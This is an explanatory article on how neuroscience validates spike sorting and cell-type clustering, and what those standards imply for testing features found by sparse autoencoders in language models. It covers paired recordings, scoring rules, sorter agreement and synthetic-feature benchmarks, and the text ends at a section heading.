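# Neuroscience validation standards applied to features found by sparse decomposition of AI models

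## Units, cell types and model features

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers, who study how trained AI models work internally, both rely on algorithms that separate mixed signals. An electrode in the brain records many neurons at once, and a spike-sorting algorithm assigns each electrical impulse to the neuron that probably produced it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers then treat the output as an inventory of the neurons near the electrode or the properties the model represents.

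Algorithms that sort neural recordings into units, or model activations into features, return a list even when the input is mostly noise. Neuroscientists have had decades to learn how often their lists are wrong. They test their methods on recordings for which they know the right answer, use statistics to detect contaminated results, silence cells in experiments, and repeat the work in other laboratories. Interpretability researchers began applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models in earnest only around 2023, and they have fewer agreed ways to tell a genuine feature from an artefact.

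### Spike sorting

A neuron at rest keeps a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. When it fires, the voltage swings towards positive values and returns within about a millisecond. This briefly changes the electrical field in the surrounding tissue, and an electrode there records the change as a spike. According to *From End to End*, a review of recording and sorting methods by Bod, Rokai and colleagues (2022), a single wire can detect spikes from up to about 140 micrometres away, and many neurons may lie within that distance. The wire's trace is the sum of all their spikes plus slower voltage changes from the wider population, and it does not show which cell fired when. *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* (Ardelean and Portase, 2025) repeats an old comparison with a cocktail party, where a listener tries to follow one guest while several talk at once.

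Sorting usually begins with a filter that removes frequencies below roughly 300 to 500 hertz, where the slow population signals lie. The sorter then finds the moments when the filtered trace $x$ crosses a threshold, which it sets as a multiple of the background noise. The ordinary standard deviation would overstate the noise, because the spikes themselves inflate it, so a common formula uses the median:

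$$\sigma = \operatorname{median}\left(\frac{|x|}{0.6745}\right)$$

The constant is the median absolute value of normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If half the samples lie within 6.7 microvolts of zero, $\sigma$ is about 10 microvolts, and a threshold of $4\sigma$ detects deflections larger than 40 microvolts. A lower threshold lets in more noise, and a higher one misses small spikes from distant cells.

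Next the sorter cuts out a short stretch of the trace around each crossing, aligns the stretches at their peaks, and reduces each one to a few numbers that describe its shape. It often does this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the waveforms vary most. These numbers make each spike a point in a space of a few dimensions. Spikes from one neuron should fall close together, so a clustering algorithm groups nearby points. Each cluster is a unit, a set of spikes attributed to one putative neuron.

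Many sorters add template matching to clustering or use it instead. They average the spikes of a provisional unit into a template, slide the template along the recording, and mark a spike wherever it fits well. A sorter that subtracts each match before searching again can separate two spikes that overlap in time, which a clustering algorithm would treat as one odd shape.

Recording from more contacts makes it easier to tell neurons apart. A tetrode has four wires side by side, and a neuron that lies nearer to one wire than to another produces its own pattern of amplitudes across the four. Neuropixels probes carry hundreds of recording sites on a strip of silicon. Even with more contacts, spike sorting assumes that each neuron keeps a consistent waveform and that different neurons have distinguishable ones. *A Study of Non-Linear Manifold Feature Extraction in Spike Sorting* (Ardelean and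 Portase, 2025) lists noise, electrode drift and biological variability as problems for sorting. Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), who developed a leading sorter, also describe the dense overlap between the electrical fields of neighbouring cells in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*. These problems can cause a sorter to merge two neurons into one unit, split one neuron into two, miss spikes, or classify noise as a unit.

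### Clustering cells into types

Neuroscientists now rely heavily on gene expression to group cells into types. They break a piece of brain tissue into single cells or nuclei, capture messenger RNA from each, and count how many molecules came from each gene. The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each of some 20,000 genes. Most entries are zero, partly because the method misses many molecules.

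The analysis resembles the later stages of spike sorting. Researchers correct for differences in the total count per cell, keep the genes that vary most, and compress each cell to a few dozen numbers. They link each cell to its nearest neighbours and run an algorithm that divides the resulting network into clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between clusters. They then name each cluster using its marker genes, which it expresses much more strongly than the other clusters do. For example, they label a cluster of cortical neurons with high *Gad1* expression "inhibitory neurons", because *Gad1* encodes an enzyme that makes the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide the cells, because the gene counts alone do not determine this. A finer setting splits the inhibitory cluster into smaller ones with markers such as *Pvalb* and *Sst*, and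 an even finer setting splits those again.

### Neurons in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within a layer, a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) contains units that researchers also call neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to produce one number. Researchers can read this number exactly, so these neurons need no sorting, but a neuron can be hard to interpret because it may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web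 requests and Korean text.

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which an earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), developed in small artificial networks. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but when $d$ is large it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model could therefore represent $m$ properties, with $m \gg d$ in the notation of the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. Properties interfere somewhat when they occur together, but this seldom happens if each one is rare. Every neuron then contributes to many directions, so it looks polysemantic when examined alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* stated that superposition would probably generalise to real networks, but that the detailed geometry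 was much more uncertain.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and assigns equal probability to three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron comes to fire for two unrelated contexts even though only one direction is involved.

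In 2026 several researchers went further and argued that neurons are mostly readable as they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Cammarata (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, but warned that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output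 and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The dispute is recent, and if the neuron camp turns out to be right, the unmixing step becomes less necessary, but researchers will still have to show that each neuron's description is correct and that its function matters to the model.

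### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of reading individual neurons, researchers can learn directions in a model's activations, using a method that comes from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm to describe small patches of nature photographs as sums of basis images, using as few basis images as possible for each patch. The learned basis images were short oriented edges, much like the patterns that drive neurons in the primary visual cortex. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, presents the sparse autoencoder as a form of this technique, called sparse coding, applied to model activations instead of photographs.

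An SAE has two halves. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes how active each learned entry, or latent, should be:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the latents' directions $d_i$, each of length 1:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

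Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following sum small over a large sample of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

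A small example with two-dimensional activations shows what the penalty does. The dictionary has three directions at 120 degrees to one another: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The offsets are zero, and the directions themselves serve as encoder weights. For $x = (2, 0)$ the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves $(2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$ exactly. Because the three directions add up to zero, the activities $(3, 1, 1)$ and $(4, 2, 2)$ would rebuild the same point just as well. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the sparse activities $(2, 0, 0)$ have the lowest total loss of the three.

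Suppose the model represents two properties at once, one along $d_1$ at strength 2 and one along $d_2$ at strength 1. The activation vector is $(1.5, 0.87)$ and the weighted sums are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE assigns 1.5 to $d_1$ and 0 to $d_2$, so it misses the second property. Training could adjust the weights and offsets to reduce the error, but the encoder computes only one weighted sum per latent, so properties that occur together still cause mistakes.

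Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron model, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

A template-matching spike sorter fits an equation of much the same form, with waveforms in place of directions and firing times in place of activities. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, joins the two lines of work by describing a method that applies a convolutional SAE to brain recordings. Among other things, the method split the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience. Ba then asks whether such components are the true ones. The question is at least as pressing for language models, because $L$ has no term for meaning or for what later layers do with the activations. An SAE could therefore score well by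 capturing regularities in the text that the model never uses.

### Four meanings of "real"

A researcher who calls a feature real may be making any of four claims. The same four can be made about the units found by spike sorting and the cell types found by clustering gene expression. Here, "feature" means a property that the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture.

| Claim | Latent from an SAE | Unit from a spike sorter | Cluster from gene expression |
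|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model represents some distinct property here | One neuron near the electrode fired these spikes | The tissue contains a distinct kind of cell here |
| Detection | The latent is active when the property is present and only then | The unit contains all of that neuron's spikes and no others | The cluster contains all cells of that kind and no others |
| Label | The property is the one in the description | The neuron is of the stated type and in the stated place | The kind is the one that biologists know by that name |
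| Use | Later steps in the model depend on the property | The circuit or the animal's behaviour depends on the neuron's firing | The kind of cell has its own part in the circuit |

A latent can detect a property with high specificity but low sensitivity, or the reverse. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% at activations above 5, so a strong activation is a reliable sign of Arabic. Inactivity is a less reliable sign that Arabic is absent, because the latent does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead.

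To test whether the model uses the latent, the same researchers removed its contribution from the activations, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. To test whether the latent exists, they looked for a counterpart in a second model, trained from a different random starting point, and found one. They say they chose this example because Arabic script is easy to define by its characters. Most latents have vaguer subjects, such as text about fantasy games, and nobody has a simple independent test for when those subjects are present.

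A label can fail to tell readers what a neuron does, even when the neuron undisputedly exists and has a measurable effect. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron's automatically generated label covers only the text that activates it, so it leaves out the name.

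The existence claim also means different things in different columns of the table. A neuron is a physical object with a membrane and a location, regardless of what the sorter does, so if two sorters give different counts of the neurons that fired near an electrode, at least one is wrong. A cell type is a category, and competent biologists can disagree about where one type ends and the next begins, or whether a gradual range of cells has any boundary. Features are like cell types in this respect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no agreed definition of a feature, and researchers dispute whether a model has one correct dictionary. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or features are a convenient description, though the matches between separately trained models inclined them towards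 the first view.

### The case for learning from neuroscience

Hu, Jiang and colleagues make the most recent argument that interpretability should borrow its standards of inference from neuroscience, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026). They start from the rule that every inference depends on how the researcher took the measurements. For example, activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, and its results can vary with the altered input and metric the researcher chooses.

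Five principles build on that rule. The first is to treat the object of explanation, whether a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode task variables from the remaining population after excluding individually selective neurons, so a study of selective neurons alone would miss part of the organisation. The second is to distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

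The remaining principles concern mechanism. Showing that a component matters is different from showing what it does. In songbirds, for example, briefly silencing a brain area affects song differently from permanently destroying it. Researchers should also work out how the parts depend on each other. When experimenters silenced a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended, but when they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Each side could evidently hold the plan and restore the other. Researchers should also look for what stays constant across conditions and implementations, and use it to reconsider the original object of study.

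Hu and colleagues support the list with history. Neuroscientists once cited face-selective cells to explain how the brain represents objects, then turned to patterns across populations, and later to how those patterns change over time. Similarly, researchers studying image-recognition networks first admired interpretable neurons, then found that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task. The principles put the questions in a sensible order and mainly concern existence and use. However, they set no pass marks, and they give a researcher with 4,096 latents no way to estimate or count the false ones.

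Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) made an earlier case in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, also by argument and example and without new experiments. They criticized many studies for stopping once they have located a component with a causal effect, and pointed out that finding where a model holds a fact does not guarantee that editing that place will change the fact. They proposed explaining a capacity at several levels, from the task down to the implementation, and checking whether the explanation still holds with a new random starting point or a larger model. They also asked for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would very probably fail. To judge severity, a researcher has to know how likely the method is to detect that a mechanism is absent. They suggest finding this out by running the method on a system whose design is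 known.

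## Testing spike sorters against neurons whose activity is known

Neuroscientists can test a spike sorter against a known answer by recording the same neuron with two electrodes at once. In this paired recording, one electrode sits in the tissue and picks up many cells, as in an ordinary experiment, while the other sits in or against a single neuron and registers every spike it fires. The researcher gives the sorter only the many-cell recording, then compares its units with the spike times from the other electrode. Those times are the ground truth because they are measured independently of the sorter. They don't identify the cell's type, which neuroscientists determine by other methods, such as making one type respond to light.

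### Recording one neuron twice

The hard part of paired recording is bringing two electrodes to the same neuron deep in a living brain, where the researcher can't see either tip. To do this in anaesthetized rats, Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016), in *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, mounted a silicon probe and a glass pipette on motorized arms on opposite sides of the animal's head. They brought each tip in turn to the centre of a microscope image just above the brain and set its coordinates to zero there. If the two arms moved along perfectly parallel axes, equal coordinates would then mean equal positions. But even after careful mechanical alignment, the tips ended up 76 micrometres apart on average, which is too far for this purpose. A software correction, fitted to errors measured at 15 positions, cut the gap to about 10 micrometres.

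The experimenters then drove the probe into the cortex at one micrometre per second and lowered the pipette towards it, pushing a little fluid out of the pipette's tip. A rise in electrical resistance meant that the tip was nearing a cell membrane. If spikes appeared, they released the pressure and applied slight suction so that the membrane stuck to the glass. Researchers call this a juxtacellular recording because the pipette touches the cell without entering it. In eleven rats, they recorded 23 neurons within 200 micrometres of the probe.

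Many of the 23 were too faint to be much use for testing a sorter. Neto and colleagues saw large spikes on the probe only from neurons less than 50 micrometres away. Between 50 and 150 micrometres the signal ranged from 38 down to 5 microvolts, and beyond that they found no recognizable spike. This is a much shorter reach than the 140 micrometres Bod and colleagues give for a single wire.

To measure the faint signals, Neto and colleagues averaged the probe's trace around the known spike times. For one cell they averaged over 442 spikes, which reduces noise by a factor of about 21 (the square root of 442) and preserves the neuron's signal. A sorter has to detect spikes one at a time, without this averaging, so it can miss a neuron whose average signal is measurable. In one of their recordings, the pipette registered 348 spikes and a standard detection program found 386 events at those times,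 so it apparently caught every spike along with some from other cells. In another, the program found only 35 events for 150 spikes, and some of those were probably coincidences.

Researchers later used an improved version of the rig beside a Neuropixels probe, again in anaesthetized rats, to produce the spe-1 dataset. They recorded 43 neurons at estimated distances of 10 to 144 micrometres. Only 21 gave a clear spike on the probe, even after averaging, and only 10 exceeded 50 microvolts. A simple threshold on the nearest channel detected more than half of the spikes for nine of them. Fourteen neurons gave little or no signal even though they apparently lay within 50 micrometres of the probe. Some cells may be hard to detect from outside, or the probe may have bent on its way in, but the researchers could not tell which.

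Some groups record from tissue removed from the animal rather than from the living brain. *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes* reports paired recordings from 18 neurons in 14 retinas, each laid on a flat array of 252 electrodes. The researchers also deleted half or three quarters of the electrodes from the data and sorted the same spikes again to measure how much less accurate sorting would be with a coarser array.

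### Scoring a unit

To score a sorter, the researcher has to decide which of its spikes are correct. The usual rules appear in Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*. A true spike counts as a match if the unit contains a spike within one millisecond of it. True spikes without a partner are misses, and spikes in the unit without a partner are false positives. Three scores follow:

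$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{false positives}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{misses}}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{misses} + \text{false positives}}$$

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes and the sorter returns a unit with 950, of which 900 match. The sorter has missed 100 spikes and included 50 false positives. Precision is 900/950, or 0.95, recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and accuracy is 900/1,050, or 0.86. Accuracy is always lower than both precision and recall unless the unit has no misses or no false positives.

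Precision and recall also help identify the kind of error a sorter made. If a sorter merges two neurons that each fired 1,000 spikes, the resulting unit has a recall of 1 for either neuron but a precision of 0.5. If it splits one neuron into units of 600 and 400 spikes, the larger unit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. Magland and colleagues point out that these errors have different effects. Spikes from other neurons can make it seem that two neurons interact, or that a neuron responds to a stimulus. Missing spikes mostly make the neuron look less active, though they can also distort correlations.

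A unit that fires 20 times a second and is unrelated to the neuron will, by chance, have a spike within a millisecond of about 4% of the neuron's spikes. These chance matches are negligible for a sorter that scores 0.86, but they matter for one that finds only a small share of the spikes.

In *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation*, Harris, Henze and colleagues (2000) used paired recordings to quantify spike-sorting errors for the first time. They recorded 33 neurons in anaesthetized rats, with a pipette inside the cell and a tetrode nearby, and chose six data sets from three neurons that had fired enough spikes for the statistics. Nine people sorted the tetrode data by hand. Their rates of missed spikes and wrongly included spikes were typically between 0 and 30%, depending on the cell, its neighbours and the person's experience. Some people drew tight boundaries around their clusters and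 missed spikes, while others drew loose ones and included spikes that didn't belong. Each person tended to make the same kind of error across data sets.

Harris and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was unavoidable. They described each spike by 12 numbers and used half of the spikes, labeled by whether they really came from the neuron, to train a small neural network to find the best ellipsoid around the neuron's spikes. They then measured its errors on the other half. Sorters don't have these labels, so the network's error rate estimates the best that any sorter could do with those 12 numbers, although a boundary of another shape might do slightly better. The human sorters did clearly worse because they had to draw boundaries in two dimensions at a time. When a program proposed the clusters and a person then merged or split them, errors fell to between 0 and 8%, close to the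 estimated optimum, though these figures come from only three neurons.

### Inserted spikes and simulated brains

A paired recording takes a great deal of work and gives one known neuron. Researchers get many more by making a hybrid recording, in which they add spikes to a real recording at times they choose. Typically they copy the average waveform of a well-isolated neuron, scale it to the size they want, and add it to the trace at another place along the probe. The noise and background spikes are still real. However, the inserted spikes are usually more regular than natural ones, because the same waveform recurs at times unrelated to the activity of the surrounding cells.

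Hybrid data have become a standard way to compare sorting procedures. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Extracellular Electrophysiology Hybrid Evaluation Benchmark* is a public collection of mouse recordings made for these comparisons. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* describes software that runs variants of one sorting procedure on recordings with injected spikes, so that a laboratory can see how changing a single step affects accuracy.

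In a full simulation the researcher creates every neuron and so knows every spike. The simulations that Magland and colleagues collected vary widely in realism. The simplest put artificial waveforms into random noise. One of the most elaborate contains 708 model neurons, with shapes and synaptic connections based on rat cortex, in a block of 200 by 200 by 600 micrometres. Its makers shifted the simulated electrodes by 16 micrometres over 16 minutes to imitate a probe drifting through the tissue. They then cut the result into 32 pieces and shuffled them to imitate the sudden jumps caused by an animal's movement. Laquitaine, Imbeni and colleagues have since released data from a biophysical model of the rat's primary somatosensory cortex, made to study how well sorting works on dense probes.

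Even good simulated recordings may be easier to sort than real ones in ways that are hard to see in the traces. Magland and colleagues found that on paired recordings, most sorters had much lower precision than recall, which means their main error was assigning a neuron spikes that weren't its own. On simulated recordings, precision was often higher than recall. They concluded that the simulations may not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue.

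### How good the sorters are

SpikeForest, which Magland and colleagues launched in 2020, combined these kinds of evidence. It ran ten popular sorters on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, containing about 35,000 known units. Most earlier comparisons appeared in papers that introduced a new sorter, and their authors had chosen the test data. SpikeForest ran every sorter without human correction and published the data, code and settings.

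No sorter was best overall. Four (IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS) were each among the most accurate on at least six of the 13 groups of recordings. MountainSort4 did particularly well on recordings with one to four channels, IronClust on simulated and drifting recordings, and KiloSort2 on some of the smaller spikes. The best sorter therefore depended on the probe and the experiment. Five years later, Ardelean and Portase wrote that the field still had no gold-standard algorithm.

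The averages cover only neurons whose average spike was more than eight times the size of the noise. At a typical noise level of 10 microvolts, this means 80 microvolts or more, which at most about a quarter of the neurons in spe-1 would reach. The collection draws on 174 distinct paired recordings with one known neuron each, so well over 99% of the 35,000 known units come from elsewhere, nearly all of them from simulations. One group of paired recordings had 15 neurons, of which the sorters could find 11 at most. A single wrong merge or split there could shift a sorter's average by 0.05 and change which sorter came first.

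Several developers used the public recordings to improve their sorters, so the sorters may be overfitted to those recordings. Magland and colleagues thought the effect would be small, because a developer would have to fit one set of parameters to hundreds of very different recordings. This variety makes it harder to overfit to particular recordings, but it offers less protection against overfitting to a flaw that most of the simulations share, such as noise that is too clean.

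The leading sorters have changed since then. Pachitariu and colleagues tested Kilosort4 on simulations built from densely sampled waveforms of real neurons, with realistic noise and probe drift, and it did best in every condition they tested. This is good evidence that Kilosort has improved and that it outperforms its rivals when the probe drifts. However, the developers ran the comparison on simulations they designed themselves, and SpikeForest was meant to replace that kind of evidence.

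### Errors in the awake brain

Most of the paired recordings come from anaesthetized animals or from tissue in a dish, though SpikeForest included 29 from behaving mice, made with a pipette glued to a silicon probe. In *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) use paired recordings from awake mice and conclude that conventional benchmarks probably overestimate how well sorters perform in the awake brain.

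Sorters missed spikes mainly where a burst coincided with spikes from other cells. A burst is a rapid series of spikes from one neuron. The later spikes are often smaller and differently shaped, but sorters assume that a neuron's spikes all look alike. Most of the missed spikes were detected but apparently assigned to other units. Those units contained so many spikes from other neurons that merging them with the correct unit would do as much harm as good. About half of the false positives probably arose when the sorter incorrectly separated two overlapping spikes.

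Harris and colleagues had seen hints of the same problem in 2000. Their error rates rose during bursts and when many cells fired together, and the most oddly shaped spikes in one neuron's cluster were its ordinary spikes overlapped by another cell's spike. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* reports that, in simulations, all of the sorters studied did worse as spikes came closer together in time, and worse still when the two neurons had similar waveforms. Sorters based on template matching were less affected, with one exception. Koukuntla, DeWeese and colleagues, in *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting*, also trace systematic errors to sorters that don't account for natural changes in a neuron's waveform.

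The pattern of a sorter's errors matters more than their average rate. If a sorter missed 10% of a neuron's spikes at random, the neuron would look slightly less active, but most conclusions about what it responds to would still hold. If the missed spikes are those that coincide with a neighbour's, the two neurons will seem to avoid firing together. Saccomano and colleagues warn that structured errors can look like real timing relationships between neurons, and so distort conclusions about how neurons connect and how populations behave. A sorter with an accuracy of 0.9 may therefore be good enough for studying firing rates but not synchrony.

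### Units that match no neuron

Even a good paired recording tests only the unit matched to the known neuron. If a sorter returns 400 units and one matches that neuron with an accuracy of 0.95, the score is the same whether the other 399 are all real neurons or all noise. Magland and colleagues state that SpikeForest did not penalize sorters for returning false units. Its scoring rule even slightly favours sorters that return more units, because it compares each known neuron with the unit that fits it best, and more units give more chances of a good fit.

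Hybrid recordings have the same limitation. They show whether the sorter found the inserted neurons, but a unit that matches none of them may be a real cell from the original recording. Researchers can count false units only in a full simulation, where they know every neuron that fired.

The problem is worst for methods that must return a fixed number of results. The original KiloSort usually returned the number of units the user had set in advance, whatever the recording contained. Researchers also set the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder before training it. Bricken and colleagues could learn very little from their tests of the Arabic-script latent about how many of the other 4,095 latents correspond to anything in the model.

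Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, counted the false units that sorters returned from a simulated Neuropixels recording with 250 neurons. Kilosort2 was by far the best at finding the neurons and detected 245 well. It also returned 147 units that matched no neuron and 21 that duplicated others, so more than a third of its 415 units were false. Its automatic clean-up, which discards units with too many spikes in impossibly quick succession, left 241 well-detected neurons and 93 false units. A ranking by accuracy alone would have put Kilosort2 first without showing how many false units it returned. Another sorter, Tridesclous, found fewer neurons but returned very few false units.

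Spike sorting need not produce this many false units. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* describes three people who sorted 95 simulated recordings by hand. They seldom reported false units, but the number of neurons they could find levelled off as the simulations included more neurons. Those recordings were far smaller than recordings from modern probes, which nobody could sort entirely by hand.

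### What agreement between sorters adds

Without ground truth, a researcher can still run several sorters on the same recording and see which units they have in common. Buccino and colleagues ran six sorters on 15 minutes of Neuropixels data from a mouse, and each found between 187 and 628 units. The researchers counted two units as the same if at least half of the spikes matched, using the accuracy formula with one sorter's unit in place of the true neuron. By this lenient standard, all six sorters agreed on 33 of 2,031 units.

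The proportion overstates the disagreement because the total counts a neuron once for each sorter that finds it. Even perfect agreement among the six sorters would give only one in six. A fairer comparison is with the shortest list, which had 187 units. At most that many could have been common to all six sorters, and 33 (18%) were. In the simulated recording, 139 of a possible 189 (74%) were. The sorters evidently disagreed much more on real data than on simulated data, and Buccino and colleagues found similar disagreement in another laboratory's Neuropixels recording and in a retinal recording.

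They also used the simulation to test whether agreement between sorters separates real neurons from false units. Almost every false unit came from only one sorter, and just four of Kilosort2's 147 false units had a counterpart in another sorter's output. Real neurons were usually found by at least two sorters. For this recording, keeping only the units found by both Kilosort2 and IronClust would have removed 96% of the false units and kept 95% of the true ones. With other pairs of sorters, the same rule could discard a considerable share of real neurons because only one sorter had found them.

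That success may not carry over fully to real tissue. The simulated neurons fired independently of one another in random noise, so there was little to mislead two sorters in the same way. Real neurons burst and fire together, and sorters with similar assumptions may make the same mistake. Buccino and colleagues therefore compared the sorters' agreement on the mouse recording with the judgement of two experts, who inspected Kilosort2's output by eye. Both experts rejected 174 of its 446 units. Of the Kilosort2 units that at least one other sorter also found, 85% matched a unit in one expert's final list and 90% matched a unit in the other's. Of the units that only Kilosort2 found, 19% and 24% did. The experts' judgements are not ground truth either, and the two agreed on only 226 of the 351 units that at least one of them had kept.

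Disagreement between sorters is weaker evidence than agreement. *RT-Sort*, which introduces a sorter of that name, suggests that two sorters may find the same neuron but add so many false spikes that their units no longer match. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes. One sorter's unit contains all of them plus 700 false spikes, and another's contains 700 of the true spikes and no false ones. The units have accuracies of 0.59 and 0.70 against the neuron, so both would pass a threshold of 0.5. But they share only 700 of 1,700 spikes, an agreement of 0.41, so a comparison between the sorters would list them as two units that no other sorter had confirmed.

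## Testing sparse decomposition on features that are known in advance

An interpretability researcher can read every activation in a language model exactly, but has no direct way to record when one feature fires, as a neuroscientist can do for one neuron with a pipette. To test an SAE against known features, the researcher has to make or choose activations whose features are already known, train an SAE on them, and compare what it finds with those features. The activations can be entirely artificial, like a simulated neural recording, or they can come from a small model trained on a game with known rules, or from a real language model in which someone has identified or planted a few features. In the more realistic tests, the researcher knows less about which features are present.

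### 3,200 artificial features

A simulation needs no language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and added a few of them together to make each activation vector:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a direction of length 1, $b_i$ is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually near 1. About 20 features were on at once. In one version of the experiment, every feature had a 1 in 160 chance of being on. In the other, the chances ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, because real models seem to have a few common features and many rare ones.

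The test used four current SAE designs, which differ in how they keep most latents at zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each vector. BatchTopK applies the same limit to the average over a batch, so some vectors get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must produce a rough reconstruction on their own. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with a target of 20 active at a time. These settings matched the true number of features and the true number active at a time, which someone training an SAE on a real model would not know.

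To score an SAE, Korznikov and colleagues took each true feature and found the latent whose direction $d_j$ was closest to it, measured by cosine similarity:

$$R(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and they counted values above 0.8 as a match. Matches would very rarely occur by chance, because in 100 dimensions the nearest of 3,200 random directions typically reaches only about 0.35. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average vector.

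When the features had uneven frequencies, all four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common features. When the frequencies were equal, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three still explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200.

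Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room to settle on a different set of directions. They don't recommend TopK on this basis, because on activations from a real language model it did little better than versions of itself with parts frozen at random values. They therefore call its advantage an artefact of the simple setup.

### How a wrong dictionary can reconstruct well

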